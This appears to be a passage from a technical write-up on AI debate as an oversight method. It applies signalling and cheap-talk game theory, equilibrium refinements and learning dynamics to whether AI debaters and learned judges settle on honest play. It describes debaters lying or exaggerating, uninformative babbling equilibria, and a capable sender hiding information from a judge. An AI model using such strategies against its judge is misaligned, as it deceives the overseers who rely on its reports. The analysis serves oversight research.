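The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a 1996 result by Watson in which a single expert reports truthfully because its observations are correlated with the judge's. The expert must also expect the judge's information to probably lead to a decision it likes. Debaters on opposite sides cannot both meet this second condition.

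### When lying costs something

In the proof-or-noise game, a small penalty for writing proofs made babbling harder to escape. A penalty on length likewise favours noise from a debater that the judge ignores. A penalty for lying has the opposite effect. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* notes that an ignored sender who is penalised for lying will tell the truth, because that avoids the penalty. But then its messages are informative and the judge should listen to them, so ignoring everyone is no longer an equilibrium.

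Once the judge listens, a debater can gain more from lying than it loses. In the model's competitive equilibrium, both senders tell the truth when the state is far from the point at which the receiver would change its decision. Near that point, they sometimes tell the truth and sometimes exaggerate. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) finds fully revealing equilibria in a similar game, but they depend on the receiver interpreting off-path messages implausibly.

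It isn't clear what would make AI debaters worse off when they lie. Designers can penalise only the lies they detect, and debate is meant for cases where they detect few. Lying might be a natural disadvantage if a model found it harder to write a consistent false argument than a true one, which is close to Irving and colleagues' original hope for debate.

### Biased advisers with some common ground

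A judge can also learn from advisers whose biases point in different directions. Battaglini (2002) proves in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that when the unknown state has more than one dimension, two or more advisers can generally reveal it completely, however large the conflict of interest.

Suppose a city must decide how much to spend on roads and schools. One expert wants 3 million more for roads than the city would choose but agrees with the city about schools. A second expert wants 2 million more for schools but agrees about roads. The city can believe the first expert about schools and the second about roads. Neither expert gains by lying, because their reports affect only the budget on which they agree with the city.

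According to an earlier abstract of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, an honest equilibrium exists if the experts report simultaneously, their losses grow with the square of the distance from their preferred outcome, and their preferred outcomes are linearly independent. With two experts, the last condition means that their biases, measured from what the judge wants, do not lie on one line, as those of directly opposed debaters do. Opposed debaters might both be honest about matters outside their dispute, but the judge can't believe either of them on the dispute itself. Even when all three conditions hold, babbling remains an equilibrium alongside the honest one.

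*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that covers every equilibrium, under stronger assumptions. A user consults several AI advisers that each want to influence what the user does. Each adviser commits in advance to a rule for how it will converse, and the user knows these rules and responds optimally. The paper also assumes that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, plus a constant, matches the user's payoff to within an error *ε*, and that a perfectly aligned adviser could convey the best action. The user's expected payoff is then within 2*ε* of what that aligned adviser would provide.

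The paper's example is a doctor consulting models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model's objective rewards patient recovery but also sales of its sponsor's drug. Because the companies compete for the same sales, a weighted average of the objectives cancels the commercial biases and leaves only the patient's interest. The proof uses the fact that in equilibrium no model gains by switching to the rule that is best for the user. Averaging these conditions with the same weights shows that the user cannot gain much from such a switch either.

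The first assumption is far from true when debaters only want to win. Any weighted average of their payoffs depends only on the verdict, while the judge's payoff depends on whether the verdict is correct. The smallest possible *ε* is one half, so the theorem guarantees only that the judge's payoff is within 1 of the best possible, which is always true.

The result changes if each debater earns 10% of its reward for a correct verdict and 90% for winning. The average of their payoffs is then 0.55 when the verdict is correct and 0.45 otherwise. Subtracting 0.45 and multiplying by ten gives exactly the judge's payoff, and Collina and colleagues note that rescaling the weights leaves this theorem unchanged. A small common interest in the truth would therefore be enough for the theorem to apply, though designers could reward it only on questions whose answers they know.

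The theorem also depends on commitment. Without it, the same debaters are playing a cheap-talk game, and babbling is an equilibrium whatever their rewards. Commitment helps even debaters who care only about winning. If the prior probability of "yes" is 0.4, a yes-debater never wins when the judge hears only noise, but wins 40% of the time if it commits to reporting the truth. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study opposed senders who can commit. Collina and colleagues summarise the result as full revelation in every equilibrium, under a technical condition on the senders' payoffs.

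### When real evidence never appears in training

The results on checkable evidence assume that a debater who shows a valid proof gets the right verdict. A fixed judge that checks proofs ensures this, but a learned judge may not. Training adjusts the judge only on transcripts that occur. If these are all noise, a judge that would accept a valid proof and one that would reject it earn the same reward, so training does not favor the first. A debater that then happens to find a proof may lose with it and learn not to show one again.

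Game theorists usually rule this out by requiring players to respond sensibly even to messages that are never sent in equilibrium, and the only sensible response to a valid proof is to accept it. Training doesn't impose this requirement.

Removing the penalty for checking helps only if provers send some proofs. In the proof-or-noise game, checking is worthwhile when the proof rate exceeds one eighth. Without the penalty, any rate above zero would be enough. But if provers send a proof in one true case out of a thousand, checking changes only four verdicts in ten thousand, and random variation between training batches could easily hide that gain.

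A language model acting as judge already has some ability to recognise good evidence from its earlier training on human text, and this may be enough to get honest play started. But if the judge then sees only worthless arguments for a long time, it can lose that ability without losing any reward. Designers can counter this by adding debates with real evidence to the judge's training data. Valid proofs would have to be common enough in that data for the judge to earn more reward by checking evidence than by ignoring it. The judge would also have to generalise from these examples to whatever evidence the debaters later produce.

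## Which equilibria do signalling and cheap-talk theory rule out?

A sensible judge can respond to a valid proof in only one way, but most messages a prover can write are not proofs. The right response to one of these depends on what kind of prover would write it. The judge can learn this from experience if provers often write such messages. But if they never do, the judge can believe anything about a prover who would, and no verdict will ever prove that belief wrong. Some of these off-path beliefs sustain bad equilibria. Game theorists have proposed several refinements to restrict them, but the best-known ones work only when sending a message itself lowers the sender's payoff.

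### Derivations that take effort

Suppose that half of all provers have a right answer and half have a wrong one. A prover can support its answer with a derivation of any length, and the judge's grade is its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. For simplicity, the judge learns only the derivation's length. The prover's payoff is the grade minus the effort of writing, which is 0.1 per page for a right answer and 0.2 per page for a wrong one, because a false argument is harder to keep consistent. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) traces models of this kind to Michael Spence's account of education, in which able workers get degrees to set themselves apart because studying is easier for them.

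In one equilibrium, every prover writes two pages. The judge gives them all 0.5, so provers with right answers earn 0.3 and those with wrong answers earn 0.1. The judge would give any other length 0, believing that only a prover with a wrong answer would write it. This belief is arbitrary, but it is never tested because no prover writes any other length. Similar beliefs support pooling at any length up to two and a half pages. They also support equilibria in which provers with wrong answers write nothing and those with right answers all write some fixed length between five and ten pages.

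Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, proposed restrictions on such beliefs, the best known being the intuitive criterion. Under this criterion, a judge who sees an unexpected message disregards any kind of sender that would lose by sending it however favourably the judge interpreted it, as long as some other kind could gain. In the two-page equilibrium, a five-page derivation is unexpected. Even with a grade of 1, a prover with a wrong answer would earn 1 − 1 = 0, less than the 0.1 it already has, while a prover with a right answer could earn 0.5 instead of 0.3. The judge should therefore conclude that the answer is right and give it a 1. Provers with right answers will then write five pages, so the criterion rules out the two-page equilibrium.

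The same reasoning rules out equilibria with needlessly long derivations. If provers with right answers all write eight pages, one of them could write six and still be believed, because six pages would cost a prover with a wrong answer 1.2, more than it would gain by being believed. Only the five-page equilibrium survives, and in it the judge is always right.

The criterion does not restrict how the judge interprets a three-page derivation in the two-page equilibrium, because both kinds of prover could gain from sending one. A stricter condition called D1 compares the grades that would tempt each kind. A prover with a wrong answer gains if the grade is above 0.7, and one with a right answer gains if it is above 0.6. Any grade that tempts a prover with a wrong answer therefore also tempts one with a right answer, so D1 requires the judge to attribute the derivation entirely to provers with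 right answers. Divinity, a milder condition introduced by Banks and Sobel (1987), requires only that the judge not lower its estimate below the original 0.5, and a grade of 0.5 for three pages would tempt neither kind.

The intuitive criterion singles out the five-page equilibrium when there are two kinds of prover, but it may not when there are three. Suppose there is an equally large third group whose answers are half right and deserve a grade of 0.5, and each page they write lowers their payoff by 0.15. Suppose also that they and the provers with wrong answers write nothing and get 0.25, while provers with right answers write five pages. A half-right prover could show that its answer isn't wrong by writing four pages, but the judge might then grade it 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 it loses by writing them. D1 does rule out this equilibrium, using a deviation to one page. The lowest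 grade that would make writing that page worthwhile is 0.40 for provers with half-right answers, 0.45 for those with wrong answers and 0.60 for those with right answers. Under D1, the judge must therefore take the page as a sign of a half-right answer and grade it 0.5, which leaves the prover with 0.35 instead of 0.25.

*Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria* (Eső and Schummer, 2008) shows that, in a broad class of costly-signalling games, only the outcome selected by the D1 criterion is immune to deviations that the receiver could attribute to exactly one set of senders.

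These refinements have weaknesses even where they apply. If the judge followed D1 and gave three pages a grade of 1, provers with wrong answers would write three pages too, and the judge's inference would become false. Cho and Kreps imagined a deviating sender making a short speech about why only a sender of its kind would deviate. *Lecture 3* of Wolitzky's (2024) MIT course on game theory describes the "Stiglitz critique" of this idea, which is that if players can make such speeches, the model should include them and what receivers infer from them. Sobel points out that the surviving equilibrium doesn't depend on how common each kind of sender is. If 99% of provers had right answers, those provers would still write five pages and earn 0.5, although they could earn 0.99 if nobody wrote anything.

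The refinements also don't favour equilibria for being informative. In an example from Cho and Kreps, retold in Wolitzky's lecture, a sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Strong senders prefer beer for breakfast and weak ones prefer quiche, but both care more about avoiding a duel, and the receiver wants to duel only with the weak. Everyone having beer is an equilibrium, and so is everyone having quiche. The intuitive criterion rules out the quiche equilibrium because only a strong sender could gain by switching to beer. In the beer equilibrium, the receiver still can't tell the strong from the weak.

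Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, tested whether people behave as the refinements predict. Volunteers played several small games for ten or more rounds each, with a new random partner every round. Most of the games had one equilibrium that passed a given refinement and another that failed it. In rounds six to ten, 68% of outcomes matched the equilibrium that passed the intuitive criterion, and only 3% matched the one that failed. For divinity, the figures were 43% and 10%. For universal divinity, a condition close to D1, they were 37% and 32%, so the stricter refinement predicted little. Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, found that changing the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria could lead players to the less refined equilibrium.

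### Why free messages escape these tests

All these arguments assume that a page takes one kind of prover more effort to write than another. If derivations take no effort, a given grade gives provers with right and wrong answers the same incentive to deviate, so the judge can infer nothing from a deviation.

Even when senders want different things, the standard refinements fail for cheap talk, because any equilibrium outcome can also arise in an equilibrium where every message is sent. Suppose senders in some equilibrium say "red" and never "blue". In another equilibrium, those who said "red" toss a coin between the two words, and the receiver treats both words alike. The outcome is the same, but there is no longer an unsent message whose interpretation a refinement could restrict. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, conclude that refinements like the intuitive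 criterion and divinity cannot select among cheap-talk equilibria.

### Messages that already have a meaning

The coin-tossing argument treats words as empty labels. In 1993 the economist Joseph Farrell proposed assuming instead that players share a language and can always say something new in it. Suppose that, in some equilibrium, a sender says "I belong to *G*", where *G* is a set of senders. If the receiver believed this and responded accordingly, some senders might do better than in the equilibrium. Sobel's survey defines *G* as self-signalling if those senders are exactly its members. The statement is then credible because only senders for whom it is true would want to make it. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no set is self-signalling relative to it.

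Neologism-proofness rules out babbling in Garrido-Merchán's two-symbol game, where the players' interests coincide. Under babbling, the receiver guesses and both players earn 0.5. If the sender said "the state is A" and the receiver believed it, a sender in state A would earn 1 and a sender in state B would earn 0. Only the sender in state A would gain, so the statement is credible and babbling fails the test.

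If a prover wants the judge to accept regardless of the truth, however, its statement "The claim is true" isn't credible, because being believed would benefit the prover whether the claim was true or false. Babbling therefore passes the test, and literal meaning doesn't rule it out, just as it doesn't when debaters argue fixed sides.

### A sender with a small bias

Crawford and Sobel's model covers cases between shared and opposed interests. Suppose the sender is a system that knows the quality of a piece of work, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver wants its estimate to match the true quality, and the sender wants the estimate to be 0.05 higher. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the estimate and the value it wants. If the receiver believed every number it heard, the sender would add 0.05 to the true quality, so a literal report of the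 exact quality can't be an equilibrium.

The sender can still credibly say which of a few ranges, or cells, contains the quality, and the receiver then estimates the middle of that cell. At a cut between two cells, the sender must be indifferent between the two estimates, so the estimate it wants must lie halfway between them. This makes each cell longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2 here. An equilibrium can have one cell, which is the babbling equilibrium, two cells of lengths 0.4 and 0.6, or three cells of lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. Four cells are impossible because their lengths must add up to 1, but would add up to 1.2 even if the first cell had length zero.

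| Cells | Cuts | Receiver's estimates | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 0.016 |

The sender's average loss is 0.0025 more than the receiver's in every equilibrium, so before the sender learns the quality, both players prefer three cells. But a sender that already knows the quality may prefer a different equilibrium. For example, if the quality is 0.45, babbling gives the sender exactly the estimate it wants. The shared preference therefore isn't a strong reason to expect three cells.

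Neologism-proofness rules out all three equilibria, so it can't be used to predict which one will be played. In the three-cell equilibrium, a sender could say "the quality is above 0.756". If the receiver believed this, it would estimate 0.878 instead of 0.733. Senders gain from this change exactly when the quality is above 0.756, so the set is self-signalling. The other two equilibria fail in the same way, with thresholds of 0.6 for babbling and 0.733 for two cells. The objection may not last, though. Once senders with qualities above 0.756 use the new statement, the old message for the top cell comes only from qualities between 0.467 and 0.756, and the receiver should lower its estimate for that message to 0.611. A sender with a quality of 0.7 would then also prefer to claim more than 0.756, and the statement would stop being credible.

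Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed a weaker condition, "no incentive to separate", that concerns only the lowest sender, here one with a quality of 0. An equilibrium satisfies it if this sender does at least as well as it would if the receiver knew its quality. The sender wants an estimate of 0.05 and would get 0 if the receiver knew its quality, which misses by 0.05. Babbling gives it 0.5 and the two-cell equilibrium gives it 0.2. These miss by 0.45 and 0.15, so in both cases it would rather reveal its quality. The three-cell equilibrium gives it 0.067, which misses by only 0.017, so only this equilibrium satisfies the condition. Chen, Kartik and Sobel prove that equilibria with the largest number of cells always satisfy it in the Crawford-Sobel model, and that no others do under a regularity condition, which this example meets.

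They single out the lowest sender because senders are biased upwards. The receiver therefore has little reason to doubt a sender that admits to the lowest quality, but good reason to doubt one that claims high quality. If senders could prove that their quality is no higher than it really is, the lowest sender would use this proof to break the babbling equilibrium, and no new equilibria would appear. The game would change much more if senders could prove that their quality is no lower than it really is. The best sender would prove its quality, then the next best, and so on until the receiver could tell every sender's quality.

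The condition does not help when the prover always wants acceptance. A prover with a wrong answer does worst when the judge knows the answer is wrong, so it never wants to reveal this, and babbling still satisfies the condition. In debate, the condition could help only if the debaters cared somewhat about the judge being right.

### A price on exaggeration

A small cost of lying, which rules out babbling as before, also favours the three-cell equilibrium.

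Suppose that overstating the quality by *x* lowers the sender's payoff by *k* times *x*². Where senders with different qualities send different numbers, the receiver can work out the true quality by correcting for the exaggeration. Overstating a little more would raise the receiver's estimate by about the same amount, which adds 2 × 0.05 per unit to the sender's payoff and subtracts 2*kx* per unit. These are equal when *x* is 0.05/*k*. The sender with the lowest quality doesn't exaggerate, and exaggeration rises towards 0.05/*k* as quality increases. This limit is 0.05 when *k* is 1. When *k* is 0.1, it is 0.5, and good senders soon run out of higher numbers to claim, so they pool at the top of the scale. Below that pool, the equilibrium is still honest even though nearly every number is false, because the receiver ends with the right estimate.

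As *k* shrinks towards zero, the game becomes cheap talk again. Chen, Kartik and Sobel prove that if higher qualities always go with higher messages, and higher messages with higher estimates, then the equilibria can approach only outcomes that satisfy their condition. In the example, such an outcome has three cells. The same result holds without lying costs if there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver always believes the message, again provided that higher qualities go with higher messages. If messages need not rise with quality, every equilibrium of the original game can be such a limit in a version with finitely many qualities, messages and estimates.

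### What people and language models say

Neologism-proofness rejects an equilibrium that has even one credible deviation, however few senders would use it. In *Equilibrium selection in experimental cheap talk games*, de Groot Ruiz, Offerman and Onderstal (2015) instead measure stability with the average credible deviation criterion, under which an equilibrium is less stable the more often senders have a credible deviation and the more they gain from it. In the example above, the best 40% of senders would want to make a credible claim to be near the top under babbling, but only the best 24% would in the three-cell equilibrium. This is a reason to think babbling is less stable, even though neither equilibrium is neologism-proof.

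*For those about to talk we salute you* (de Groot Ruiz, Offerman and Onderstal, 2013) tested the idea in a laboratory experiment where earlier refinements make no prediction. Credible deviations made equilibria less stable, and the effect was a matter of degree, as the measure predicts. An equilibrium that narrowly fails a refinement may therefore last longer than the refinement suggests.

Language models seem to behave differently from the senders in these theories. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the sender's role in the Crawford-Sobel game and collected 39,569 messages. The bias ranged from 0 to 0.12, and for the positive values the most informative equilibrium has between two and seven cells. The models didn't use cells unless prompted. They typically announced the true state plus their bias, so a receiver who knows the bias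 can subtract it to recover the state.

On a scale where 0 means no information and 1 means full revelation, the most informative equilibrium scores 0.53 at the smallest positive bias and 0.18 at the largest. The models averaged 0.96 and 0.82 at those biases, excluding one that often failed to follow the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people also revealed more than the theory predicts, and revealed less as the bias grew.

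The four reasoning models could produce the equilibrium with some help. When told how many cells the equilibrium has, they named a correct cell in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. When given a deliberately impossible number of cells, only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes corrected it and gave the true cells, so the others may have been fitting a familiar formula to whatever number they received.

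However, the experiment gave the models no reason to be vague, because the receiver was a statistical decoder fitted to each model's messages afterwards. Against this decoder, full revelation at a bias of 0.12 loses the sender 0.014 on average, while the two-cell equilibrium loses it 0.050. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply only to the receiver's equilibrium strategy, which the decoder wasn't playing. The models' openness is an encouraging starting point for training, but we don't yet know whether it would survive rewards for vagueness. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they would test this next.

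### How a trained judge reads a new message

The refinements assume that when a judge receives an unexpected message, it works out who would gain by sending it. A neural network trained on verdicts does this only if its training has taught it to. Its response to a new message depends on how it generalises from the messages it has seen, so equilibria that the refinements rule out can persist, and some that they allow can break down.

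The earlier equilibrium in which all provers write two pages depends on the judge giving a one-page derivation a grade of 0. A judge network trained only on two-page derivations would more plausibly grade one page about the same, at 0.5. Both kinds of prover would then gain by writing less, and derivations would shrink until nobody wrote anything.

If the judge also gives 0.5 to any longer derivation, the provers keep writing nothing, since extra pages take effort and don't raise the grade. The intuitive criterion rules this outcome out. A prover with a wrong answer would be worse off writing a three-page derivation than writing nothing, even if the derivation got a perfect grade, so only a prover with a right answer could have written one. But the network has no data to learn this from, as with valid proofs that never appear in training.

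Suppose instead that the judge raises its grade by 0.15 for each page. Writing more then benefits only provers with right answers, because each page lowers their payoff by 0.1 and other provers' payoff by 0.2. The two groups start to separate, even though the judge does not reason about their motives. If the grade rose by 0.25 a page, both groups would write more, and length would not help the judge tell them apart. Adding examples to the judge's training data is harder here than with valid proofs, because the designer would need to know in advance which messages only a prover with a right answer would find worth sending.

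Human receivers don't always reason about senders' motives. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* found that investors in laboratory markets based their bids mainly on what they had seen firms do. The logic behind the intuitive criterion often predicted behaviour poorly when another equilibrium was better for everyone than the one it selects. Theorists have responded by deriving refinements from models of learning, in which players sometimes try unused messages.

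A judge built from a language model could in principle do the refinement reasoning itself before giving a verdict. The reasoning models in *Truthful AI Advisors* suggest that a model able to work out an equilibrium won't necessarily use it, though those models were senders, not judges. The judge must also interpret the message correctly. In one condition of the same study, the planned decoder detected only two distinct ranges in GPT-5.5's messages, although 80% of them stated exact boundaries from the seven-cell equilibrium. The decoder had put interval numbers and interval endpoints on a single scale. A learned judge with a similar defect would treat an informative sender as nearly uninformative, and the sender would have little reason to stay informative.

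Arguments based on literal meaning apply to training better than those based on off-path reasoning. Language models begin with a shared language, and many can fairly be described as starting with the small chance of an honest sender and a trusting receiver that Chen, Kartik and Sobel had to assume. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) shows that if players can use only monotonic strategies, repeated best replies lead to a single informative equilibrium under a standard regularity condition. Training doesn't restrict models to monotonic strategies, so a sender rewarded only for the receiver's final estimate can use a higher number to mean a lower quality, as long as the receiver learns to read it that way.

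## Which equilibrium does learning reach in simple signalling games?

An equilibrium can pass every refinement even if training never comes near it. Huttegger and Zollman make this point about biology, where researchers often assume that an equilibrium they have found is a possible endpoint of evolution, without modelling the process that would lead there. Mathematicians and economists have modelled the process for small signalling games. When sender and receiver want the same thing, simple learning usually escapes babbling, though it can get stuck at a flawed code. When the receiver can already do well by guessing, or when interests conflict, the outcome depends much more on where the players start and how fast each learns.

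### Learning a code from nothing

Garrido-Merchán's two-symbol game has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. It belongs to a family of games that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. It has two perfect codes, since either signal can stand for A as long as the other stands for B. It also has pooling equilibria, in which the players succeed half the time.

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, study one of the simplest ways to learn a code. The sender has an urn for each state, holding balls labelled with signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, holding balls labelled with acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on it. The receiver draws a ball from that signal's urn and performs the act on it. Both put their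 balls back. If the act matched the state, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from.

Suppose the first success comes in state A with signal 1. The sender now uses signal 1 in state A two times out of three, and the receiver answers signal 1 with act A two times out of three. Their chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.61 in state A and 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.42 in state B, which raises the average from 0.5 to 0.514. If the next success comes in state B, the average rises to 0.556 if the sender used signal 2 and falls back to 0.5 if the sender used signal 1. The first success makes the rise more likely, because the receiver now usually answers signal 1 with act A, so in state B a success has probability 1/4 with signal 2 and only 1/6 with signal 1.

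Hu and colleagues prove that the probability of success rises on average from round to round. They credit Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov (2009) with proving that urn learners in the two-state game eventually reach one of the two perfect codes, and which one they reach depends on chance.

Replicator dynamics describes a large population in which strategies spread if they earn more than the average. In a version with separate generations, a strategy's new share is its old share times its payoff, divided by the average payoff. Suppose 60% of senders and 60% of receivers use the first code, and the rest use the second. A first-code sender succeeds with 60% of receivers and a second-code sender with 40%, so the average payoff is 0.52. The first code's share therefore rises to 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.52, or 69%, among both senders and receivers. It reaches 84% in the next generation and 96% in the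 one after that.

Each code has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the process ends at that code. In this version, the process ends at the first code if that code's shares among senders and receivers add up to more than 100%, and at the second if they add up to less. Adding strategies that ignore the state or the signal creates pooling equilibria but doesn't make them likely endpoints. Skyrms reports in *Signals* that average payoff rises along every path, which rules out cycles, and that every equilibrium except the perfect codes is unstable.

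### Codes that merge two states

With three states, learning can get stuck at an equilibrium where communication is imperfect. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 for both A and B, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for C. The receiver has to guess after signal 1, so the players succeed two thirds of the time overall. They would do better with a separate signal for B, but the sender can't gain by switching to signal 2 or 3 because the receiver responds to both with C. This can't happen with two states. If A and B share one signal there, the other signal can only be sent in A or B, and if the sender uses it more often in one state than the other, it gives the receiver information about the state.

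Hu and colleagues prove that urn learners reach every code of this flawed kind with positive probability. *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (Pawlowitsch, 2008) shows that replicator dynamics doesn't necessarily reach a perfect code either. Shared interests and unlimited time therefore don't prevent failure, though neither result shows that failure is common.

Random drift can undo a flawed code. Signals 2 and 3 both mean C, so the sender can shift from one to the other without affecting anyone's payoff. If signal 3 falls out of use, the receiver's payoff no longer depends on how it reads that signal. If its response then drifts towards B, senders in state B can adopt the signal and complete the code. *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger, 2007) finds that partial communication is vulnerable to this kind of drift, while states with no communication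 at all are always unstable. Urn learners drift less over time, because each new ball changes the proportions less in a fuller urn.

Drift out of babbling works the same way. An ignored sender loses nothing by using a spare message more in one state than in another, and a receiver that notices can then do better by listening. Drift also matters beyond Lewis games. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) cites a 1993 result by Blume, Kim and Sobel that the most informative equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game is the evolutionarily stable one, when a stable one exists.

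### When guessing already works

Skyrms introduces states with unequal probabilities as "bad news". If state A has probability 0.9, the receiver should respond to signal 2 with B only if senders use that signal more than nine times as often in B as in A. If the states were equally likely, any difference would be enough. A judge faces the same difficulty with unequal probabilities when true claims are rare.

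A whole region of starting points leads to pooling because the receiver settles on A before the signals become informative enough to affect its choice, and the senders then have no reason to make them more informative. *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals* proves a related result for players with shared interests. When states differ in probability and signals differ in cost, replicator dynamics leads to suboptimal equilibria from a set of starting points with positive measure, so a random start has some chance of leading to one.

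The proof-or-noise game has the same problem. Checking pays only when the prover sends proofs in more than one eighth of the true cases. Let *q* be the proof rate and *c* the probability that the verifier checks. Sending proofs earns the prover 0.4*c* more than sending noise, and checking earns the verifier 0.4*q* − 0.05 more than rejecting. If both follow replicator dynamics at the same speed, then

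- *q* changes at the rate *q*(1 − *q*) × 0.4*c*
- *c* changes at the rate *c*(1 − *c*) × (0.4*q* − 0.05).

When the proof rate starts low, the prover learns to write proofs while the verifier learns to stop reading them. Learning reaches the honest equilibrium if *q* passes one eighth before *c* reaches zero. The quantity *q*^(1/8) × (1 − *q*)^(7/8) ÷ (1 − *c*) stays constant along any path, which determines exactly which starting points lead to honesty. The table also gives the result when the prover is penalised 0.01 for each proof, the penalty that made the babbling equilibrium strict.

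| Initial proof rate | Initial checking rate needed, free proofs | Initial checking rate needed, proofs cost 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 7% |
| 1% | 19% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 42% |

The honest equilibrium has a large basin even though the initial proof rates are far below one eighth. The penalty on proofs shrinks the basin only slightly, although it seemed decisive when the players were already at the babbling equilibrium. The players' relative learning speed matters far more. With free proofs and an initial proof rate of 1%, a verifier that learns ten times as fast as the prover has to start by checking 87% of the time to reach the honest equilibrium, because if it starts lower it stops checking before the prover has improved. A verifier that learns ten times more slowly needs to start at only 2%.

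### Why exploration both helps and hurts

A fast receiver is less of a problem when the receiver loses nothing by listening and the players have the same interests. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) analyse Crawford and Sobel's game with a sender that uses Q-learning. The sender keeps a running estimate of the reward for each state and message, and usually sends the message with the highest estimate for the current state. The receiver knows the sender's current policy and always makes the best estimate of the state given the message.

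If the sender has no bias, learning moves the players away from babbling. Suppose the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in a low state. The receiver then lowers its estimate on hearing that message, so sending it earns the sender more in that state and less in high ones. The sender therefore uses it more in low states and less in high ones, which makes it more informative still. In 1,000 simulated runs with 21 states, all starting from babbling, the players achieved at least 98.0% of the possible gain over babbling. Calvano and colleagues prove a lower bound for any run that converges, and the bound approaches 100% as the states become more finely divided.

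None of these runs ended in full revelation, and neither did 1,000 runs that began there. The sender tries random messages while it is learning, so even when a message is truthful, the receiver can't be sure which state it came from. The receiver hedges by moving its estimates towards the middle. The sender then gains by exaggerating when the state is extreme, and several extreme states end up sharing a message. When the sender reduced its exploration very slowly, it nearly always moved from these shared messages to full revelation.

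Too much randomness can also make babbling stable. Calvano and colleagues show that Q-learning of this kind follows a replicator equation with an added pull towards random choice. If we apply this equation to both players in the two-state Lewis game, raising the first code's share from 50% to 51% gives it a payoff advantage of 0.02. The pull back towards random choice is 0.04 times the weight on randomness. When that weight is above one half, the players therefore return to babbling, even though their payoffs are identical.

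### Learning under conflicting interests

In a zero-sum signalling game, learning may not settle. Suppose a sender in the two-state game earns 1 when the receiver is wrong. If most senders use the first code, receivers learn to read it, so senders switch to the second, receivers follow, and the cycle repeats. Under continuous replicator dynamics, these cycles continue indefinitely, and the signals are informative almost all the time. Yet receivers are right only half the time on average, because they spend as long misreading the current code as reading it correctly. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) cites Wagner's (2012) proof that dynamics that never converge can sustain some information transfer in a zero-sum game. Informative messages therefore help a judge only if it keeps up with their changing meaning.

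The results are more encouraging when the players' interests partly conflict. Condorelli and Furlan simulated two simple learners playing a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with six states. Neither learner remembers past rounds, and both explore less over time. All 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias converged, mostly to a Nash equilibrium. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, where full revelation is impossible but babbling isn't the only equilibrium, the players reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. More exploration brought them closer to the most informative one. But when low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver could do worse than under babbling, while the sender did better.

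Calvano and colleagues obtain a different result with a receiver that adjusts immediately. They prove that none of the equilibria is stable once the bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states, so the sender's policy keeps changing. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, senders with high states share one or more messages, and each sender with a lower state learns to use the message of a slightly higher state. The lowest message eventually falls out of use, except in random exploration, and the receiver comes to read it as uninformative. Senders with middle states then find it useful and adopt it, and the cycle repeats.

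Both players did better in these cycles than in the best equilibrium, because the receiver always knew the current code. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver had to learn the code, and exploration in their simulations fell to zero, which may be why their players settled. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver that lags behind the sender's changing code would learn less, and that play might collapse into babbling. A learned judge that trains more slowly than its debaters would lag in this way. In the proof-or-noise game, however, a slow verifier helps, because it gives the prover time to learn to write proofs.

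Noukhovitch and colleagues used small neural networks instead of tables of estimates. The sender sees a target direction on a circle, and the receiver's target is some number of degrees away. The sender transmits one symbol, the receiver picks a direction, and each one's loss is the angle between that direction and its own target. Without communication, each would be wrong by 90 degrees on average. They trained the sender by policy gradient, which makes outputs more likely if they scored higher than expected, and added a bonus for randomness.

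Less information got through when the targets were further apart. Communication was negligible and chaotic at 120 degrees. At 180 degrees, where the game is zero-sum, the messages became uninformative after some early instability. These results are averages over five training runs at the best settings from a search of 100, so they show what such networks can learn more than what they usually learn.

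When the sender could transmit a number instead of a symbol, the receiver often worked out its own target even when the two players' targets were 120 or 150 degrees apart. The sender then did worse than if it had said nothing. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation and recommend metrics that require both sides to benefit. An overseer would welcome the same result in debate, because a judge should learn the truth even when that is against a debater's interest. But the receiver may lose this advantage against a more capable sender that learns to hide the information.

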